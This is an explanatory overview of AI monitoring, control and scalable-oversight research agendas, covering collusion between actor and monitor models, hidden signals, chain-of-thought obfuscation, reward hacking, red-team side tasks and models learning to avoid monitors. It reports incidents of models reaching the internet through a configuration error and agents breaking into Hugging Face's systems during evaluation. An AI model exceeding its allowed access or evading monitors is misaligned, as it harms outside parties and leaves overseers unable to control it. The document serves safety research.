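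Under this rule, a grader can still penalize cheating visible in the model's actions or output. Separate monitors read the reasoning and alert people. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way.

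The rule makes graders less accurate. Like a monitor that reads only actions, a grader that can't see the reasoning will miss some cheating it would otherwise have caught, and will reward it. OpenAI accepts this to keep the model's reasoning reliable for monitoring.

It may not get all of that benefit. A penalty on outputs can still change the chain of thought indirectly, and OpenAI asks graders in its guidelines to apply such a penalty. GPT-6 Astra also became less monitorable, although OpenAI was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on the model's reasoning. Keeping graders away from the reasoning removes one known cause of obfuscation, but a developer still has to measure whether the reasoning remains informative. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. Measuring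 it during training lets the company go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, an option Korbak and colleagues had suggested.

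## Which research questions and groups belong to each agenda

OpenAI's rule separates graders from monitors within one company. Published research agendas often make a similar distinction, but the boundary varies among them.

### Anthropic's questions about monitoring

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, published in 2025, collects open problems that members of its Alignment Science team considered important. It gives scalable oversight its own heading and puts run-time monitoring under "AI control", which means deploying a model with enough safeguards that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Anthropic presents the list as a sample of problems and says it lacks the capacity to pursue many of them itself, so the list is better evidence of how the company divides the field than of what its staff work on.

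In behavioural monitoring, one AI (the monitor) screens the inputs and outputs of another (the actor). The monitor can be a weaker model that the developer trusts, such as GPT-3.5 reading code by GPT-4, or an untrusted model, such as a second copy of the actor. Anthropic's main concern is that the monitor may fail in exactly the runs where the actor misbehaves, because the actor has manipulated it or the two are colluding. An error rate measured on ordinary runs would not reveal this. The list suggests four directions:

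- Make collusion harder, for example by paraphrasing the actor's output before the monitor reads it. This could destroy a signal hidden in the wording of a code comment. An experiment could tell two copies of a model to cooperate, then compare the monitor's recall with and without paraphrasing. It would also have to check that the paraphraser doesn't remove evidence of the attack.
- Train better monitors on synthetic data that realistically captures sophisticated, malicious behaviour. Storf and colleagues tested one version of this.
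- Estimate failure rates for extremely rare catastrophes.
- Monitor actors that remember earlier episodes or can pass messages to other copies. Researchers would need attacks spread over several runs, each of which looks harmless alone.

Rare failures are hard to measure directly. If a monitor stops every attack in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. To show that it fails less than once in a million attacks, researchers would need about three million attacks without a failure. They will have to estimate the rate indirectly, perhaps from how it changes as attacks become more skilful, and justify the extrapolation.

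Anthropic also asks whether developers can monitor a model's activations, for instance with a probe that detects when it is writing insecure code. A weak monitor that reads the code may overlook a vulnerability that the stronger model understands, but the stronger model's activations may reveal it. However, developers usually train probes on synthetic examples, and these probes may not work on what the model itself writes. Researchers could test this by comparing a probe's recall on new synthetic examples with its recall on real bad outputs from the model, but they usually lack real bad outputs.

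Both approaches need examples of the misconduct in question, which aren't available for failures nobody has thought of. Anomaly detection instead looks for unusual inputs or computations. If a user finds a rare jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals) and the ordinary monitor misses it, an anomaly detector might still flag the prompt as unusual. Staff could then label it and use it to improve the monitor. A useful study would count how many harmless anomalies staff have to review for each such discovery. Anthropic would also like a detector for inputs where a strong model understands something that a weak one doesn't, and knew of no work on that problem.

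Another monitoring question appears under adversarial robustness. An attacker may split a harmful task into requests that look innocent, so Anthropic wants methods that examine sets of queries and infer the larger task.

### Anthropic's questions about scalable oversight

The scalable oversight questions are about training signals that are noisy, systematically wrong or too expensive. Anthropic considers systematic errors the hardest problem when the model is smart enough to exploit them.

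Random errors by a judge do less harm than consistent ones. If a judge is wrong at random one time in five, correct answers still earn an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so training favours the correct answers. Collecting more verdicts averages out random errors, but it doesn't help when the judge always approves a certain kind of wrong answer.

Anthropic proposes studying this problem with planted errors. Researchers start with a true reward, such as known answers to mathematics problems, and add a systematic error. They train the model on the flawed reward, with or without a method such as debate, and score it against the true one. Before training, they make sure the model understands the error, perhaps by explaining it in the prompt, because otherwise a good result might only mean that the model hadn't found it. In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, by contrast, the model had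 to discover the judge's weakness for itself.

The other questions are about getting good results from imperfect oversight:

- **Recursive oversight:** Can a flawed reward R help to produce a better one, R′, and then R″? Researchers could train assistants on R, use them to help judge new work, and measure each version's errors against R*. They would have to measure every round, since a process that helps once may do harm later.
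- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** When does a strong model do better than the weak overseer that trained it? Anthropic suggests using overseers of several sizes, comparing familiar tasks with novel ones, and trying supervision of individual steps. Novel tasks are important because a strong model may do well on familiar ones by recalling what it saw in pretraining.
- **Easy-to-hard generalisation:** Are accurate labels on easy tasks worth more than inaccurate labels on the hard tasks a developer cares about? Researchers could spend the same labelling budget on each, test both models on hard problems with known answers, and repeat this with different amounts of error in the labels.
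- **Honesty:** Do honest answers have a common structure inside the model, so that developers can recognise them without knowing the right answer? Anthropic especially wants tests on models that have learned to give untruthful answers. FAR.AI's work with lie detectors is a partial test.

Probes belong to both agendas. They count as scalable oversight when they help make up for a flawed reward, and as control when people use them to look for misconduct in a running model. This fits the idea of classifying a check by how people use its results.

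### Where other organisations draw the line

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, by Shah and colleagues, separates amplified oversight from monitoring, and so does the company's team structure. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the company has an amplified oversight team and a separate Loss of Control team that works on control and alignment evaluations.

The Alignment Project, a research fund of over £15 million led by UK AISI, also supports work on two problems. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes the first as preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they may attempt them, and the second as designing systems that don't attempt them. Monitoring helps with the first, while scalable oversight mainly helps with the second because better rewards should produce better-behaved models.

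The Alignment Project fund asks cognitive scientists how to reduce systematic errors in the human ratings used to train models. Researchers could give more weight to confident raters, pool several ratings, or let raters discuss an answer before they score it. They could also give raters more time, but would then get fewer labels.

When people audit suspicious activity, nearly everything they see may be harmless, so they may stop paying attention before a real attack arrives. They may also be unfamiliar with the code or lack permission to see the sensitive data. Pooling ratings wouldn't solve any of these problems. The Alignment Project suggests trials that compare auditing procedures and measure how much AI tools help.

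Researchers on the two agendas also need different benchmarks. For scalable oversight, UK AISI wants a test of how well reward models judge research advice, which often has no single right answer. Scores on this test shouldn't rise simply because models improve in general through more compute and training on checkable tasks. UK AISI also wants a set of debate questions on which a dishonest model could win with an obfuscated argument.

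For control, UK AISI wants realistic copies of an AI company's infrastructure in which a red team tries to get a model to complete a harmful side task. The main tasks should be too hard for weaker models, because otherwise the developer could use a weaker model that it trusts. The side task also shouldn't require tools or permissions that the main task doesn't need. If it did, the defenders could flag any use of them, and the experiment would provide little evidence about subtler attacks.

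UK AISI reports that the fund received more than 800 applications and selected 60 projects in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The fund is now closed to applications, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* instead puts monitoring and scalable oversight in neighbouring sections of its chapter on control. Its chapter on development covers how to turn human feedback into a faithful training signal and how to avoid reward hacking. Debate, when used as a reward, is therefore in a different chapter from the problem it is meant to solve.

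This arrangement follows from sorting research by the stages of a system's life. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document, but they don't necessarily all use its categories. According to its glossary, other authors define the terms differently.

The Singapore Consensus also warns of a risk in each agenda. Using monitors' outputs as an optimisation signal when developing a system may make the monitors less reliable, and scalable oversight may help developers build systems too capable for people to monitor reliably. The Consensus recommends research on how to verify AI overseers, since developers increasingly use AI for oversight.

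The section on scalable oversight also covers guardrails made from AI systems that don't pursue goals of their own. One example is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio that has received money from the Alignment Project. Such a system could estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would break a safety rule, and block the action if that probability is too high. This is a form of monitoring because the estimate is used to decide whether the action goes ahead.

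### Current programmes

Some organisations work on both agendas, and some of their safety research belongs to neither. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a scheming team and a monitoring team. The scheming team wants to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. The answers would affect what both agendas require, but the questions aren't about how to build a judge or a monitor. The monitoring team does research and develops Watcher, a product that can block or redirect coding agents in real time and analyse their past runs.

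*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI code reviewer that fits both agendas to some extent. The table classifies this and other recent work by what people do with the verdict.

| Group | Document | Question | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic's research directions, 2025 | How can training and monitoring work when a model can exploit their errors? | Both, under separate headings |
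| OpenAI | Tarre, 2026 | Can a monitor cover nearly all internal coding agents? | Monitoring |
| OpenAI | Trębacz and colleagues, 2025 | Can an AI reviewer find serious bugs without too many false alarms? | Monitoring, with related checks in training |
| Google DeepMind | Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Does training a critic reduce reward hacking? | Supervision |
| UK AISI | Taylor and colleagues, 2026 | What could make it harder to detect misconduct? | Mostly monitoring |
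| UK AISI | The Alignment Project's cognitive science questions | How can people give better ratings and audit suspicious activity? | Both, as separate problems |
| Apollo Research | *A scalable monitoring research agenda*, 2026 | How much can large amounts of computing improve monitors? | Monitoring |
| METR | *Early work on monitorability evaluations*, 2026 | Can monitors catch hidden side tasks, and can agents hide them? | Monitoring |
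| FAR.AI | Cundy and Gleave, 2025 | When does a lie detector used for labelling make a model honest? | Supervision |
| Transluce | Schwettmann, 2025 | How close is a deployed system to failure? | Depends on the use |
| MIT | Engels and colleagues, 2025 | How does oversight change as the overseer falls further behind? | Both |
| Three universities, with OpenAI | Tests of chain-of-thought controllability | Can models control what they write in their reasoning? | Monitoring |

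A title can be misleading about which agenda a paper belongs to. Two of the four games in the MIT study are closer to monitoring than to supervision, even though its title includes "Scalable Oversight".

The non-profits in the table do more work on monitoring and testing than on supervision. Limited access to models may be one reason. An outside group can test a monitor on saved transcripts, but it has to train a model to study a reward properly. FAR.AI did this with open Llama models, which are much weaker than the models inside leading laboratories. Still, a dozen documents are too few to show how much effort each group puts into each agenda, especially since laboratories publish only part of their work.

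### Audits before release

In an audit before release, people or AI agents give a model staged tasks and report any dangerous abilities or behaviour they find. Audits belong with supervision in their timing, because they happen before deployment. The use of their results is closer to monitoring, since the developer may respond by delaying the release or adding safeguards. Audits still differ from monitoring because auditors choose the situations they test, whereas a monitor has to handle whatever a deployed model does.

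Anthropic has a separate heading for evaluating alignment, and the Singapore Consensus puts audits under risk assessment. A separate category makes sense because an auditor has to predict what a model will do in situations that haven't occurred yet, whereas a monitor can wait for the model to act. Anthropic gives the example of a model that can carry out extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in the laboratory. Predicting whether such a model will cause harm elsewhere is harder if it can recognise when it is being tested.

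The developer can still turn an audit into supervision by fine-tuning the model on the cases that the auditors found, so that their verdicts change the weights. A second audit with the same cases is then weaker evidence, because the model may have learned those cases without changing its behaviour elsewhere, so the auditors need new ones.

Audits may also become more continuous. In autumn 2026, Apollo Research published proposals for embedded evaluators, who would have persistent, deep access to a developer. If these evaluators could follow a model's runs and raise an alarm, part of their job would be monitoring.

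The word "audit" has another meaning in the Alignment Project's questions about human auditing, where it means that a person examines activity flagged by an automated filter. This is the last stage of monitoring, even if someone else audited the same model before release.

### Transluce's oversight assistants

Transluce trains specialised AI assistants to help people understand other AI systems. It divides the assistants' work into three questions: what happened, what could have happened, and why it happened. Researchers can ask each question about a model's behaviour, its internal representations or its training data.

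Docent helps people find out what happened in a large collection of transcripts. The user gives it a loose description of a behaviour, such as "sycophancy", the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Schwettmann explains that Docent turns this description into a detailed rubric for deciding which transcripts contain the behaviour. People often disagree about what counts as sycophancy, so experts can review the rubric before anyone relies on it. Using Docent is monitoring when the transcripts come from live use and staff act on the results.

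Transluce trains investigator agents to search for situations that would cause a particular failure. In one test, an investigator played a depressed user, and the model Qwen recommended self-harm. Recognising such a response is much easier than finding a prompt that produces it, so another model can score the investigator's attempts.

Rare failures make this training difficult. If a prompt causes a failure once in 100,000 responses, an investigator that samples 100 responses will see nothing 99.9% of the time. It then gets no signal about how to improve the prompt. Schwettmann describes a method that samples from a separate proposal model, which can produce the failure more often. The idea behind such methods is to weight each sample by how likely the original model was to write it:

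P(failure | x) = average over y from q of [F(y) × π(y | x) / q(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, π is the original model and q is the proposal model. F(y) is 1 if the response contains the failure and 0 otherwise. If the proposal model writes a harmful response with probability 10% and the original model with probability 0.001%, each such sample has a weight of only 0.0001. If a new prompt doubles the original model's probability, the weight doubles too, so the investigator receives a signal of progress even though the failure is still very rare. Transluce uses a lower bound on the probability, called the propensity bound, as a smoother reward.

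This search audits the model under investigation. It also supervises the investigator, because the scores change the investigator's weights. The search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often real users will encounter it. Transluce is developing realistic user simulations to help estimate that frequency.

To find out why a model behaved a certain way, researchers change the suspected cause and check whether the behaviour changes. For example, they might retrain the model without a set of training examples and see whether it is still sycophantic. If the developer then leaves those examples out of its next model's training data, the finding affects that model's weights without being used as a reward. This is similar to repairing a faulty training environment, and neither criterion classifies it clearly.

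Schwettmann presents these measurements as a complement to training on human preferences, but also says they could lead to better reward signals. The same discovery might therefore alert staff and later help train a model. Classifying each use separately makes more sense than assigning Transluce's whole programme to one agenda.

### AI code review

OpenAI's code reviewer reads pull requests (proposed changes to software) and comments on possible bugs. In the company's post, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz and colleagues call automated review a practical output monitor. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) called this work scalable oversight, because it is meant to help people's ability to check code keep up with AI's ability to write it.

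The deployed reviewer is used as a monitor. Its comments may lead someone to change or reject the code, but they don't directly change the model that wrote it. OpenAI also uses automated checks as rewards when it trains models to write code, and those checks are supervision. Trębacz and colleagues argue that reviewers for deployment and checks for training need different designs.

A comment from the deployed reviewer is worth making only if its expected benefit is greater than its cost. OpenAI writes the value as

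P × C_saved − C_verification − (1 − P) × C_false alarm

where P is the probability that the comment is correct. The value is positive when

P > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, a developer needs ten minutes to check any comment, and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of damage to trust. The reviewer should comment only if the comment is more than 37.5% likely to be correct. In training, no person has to read the comment, and if a false alarm does two minutes' worth of harm, it makes sense to act on any comment that is more than about 3% likely to be correct.

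These numbers are invented, but they fit the company's choices. OpenAI prefers high precision in the deployed reviewer, because developers will ignore or switch off a tool that raises too many false alarms. The company accepts oversensitive checks in training, where the main goal is to catch as many mistakes as possible. Training checks can also use extra information about the task, while the deployed reviewer has to infer what a developer intended.

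According to Trębacz and colleagues, using one verifier for both jobs risks failing at both. A model that learns to score well with its grader may write overly cautious or stylised code, which is harder to review and more annoying to use. OpenAI therefore trains code review as a separate task, but the reviewer and the code generator still use the same underlying model.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. It commented on 36% of those that Codex had written entirely in the cloud. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. OpenAI concluded that the reviewer remained similarly effective on AI-written code and that oversight had not meaningfully weakened.

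The percentages only weakly support that conclusion. They measure something close to precision, but a model that learned to avoid its reviewer would reduce recall. The reviewer would make fewer comments, and developers might still accept the same share of them.

Another of OpenAI's tests measured recall more directly. Researchers took bugs that people had already confirmed and measured how many the reviewer found with different amounts of compute. It found a large share even with little compute, but as compute was reduced, its performance fell faster on Codex-written code than on human-written code. The test leaves out any bug that the earlier reviewer missed. OpenAI also reports fewer bug fixes after code is merged, but gives no figures. This could be better evidence because it doesn't depend on the reviewer's comments.

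Trębacz also suggested using information from deployment as an extra training signal for recursive reward modelling. Training only a separate reviewer on developers' reactions would leave the coding model unchanged. Here the two share weights, so training the reviewer could also change how the model writes code. An AI developer would have to check for this even if it never used review comments as a reward for coding.

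### Monitoring of training and test runs

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was evaluating them internally. Because the agents had already affected an outside company, an alarm was needed to stop them, and one that only helped to improve the next version would have been little use. Even so, sorting checks by when they happen would class any check on those runs as supervision, or perhaps auditing, because the models were still being tested.

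An evaluation measures whether an agent can complete a task, while a monitor checks whether it stays within the limits of the test. A single run may need both, because an agent could earn a high score for hacking in a run that somebody should have stopped. Scoring can wait until the run ends, but the monitor has to raise an alarm while the agent is still running.

Monitoring therefore has to cover training and testing as well as deployment whenever an agent has tools that might reach the outside world. The Singapore Consensus describes control as managing a system after its development, but monitoring that starts then is too late for these cases.

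If a monitor interrupts an attempt during training, the software may record a score of zero because the task is unfinished. That score penalizes the model for triggering the monitor, even if nobody meant to train on the alarm, and the model may learn to avoid the monitor. Leaving every attempt at that task out of the update, as with flagged cheating, would prevent this.
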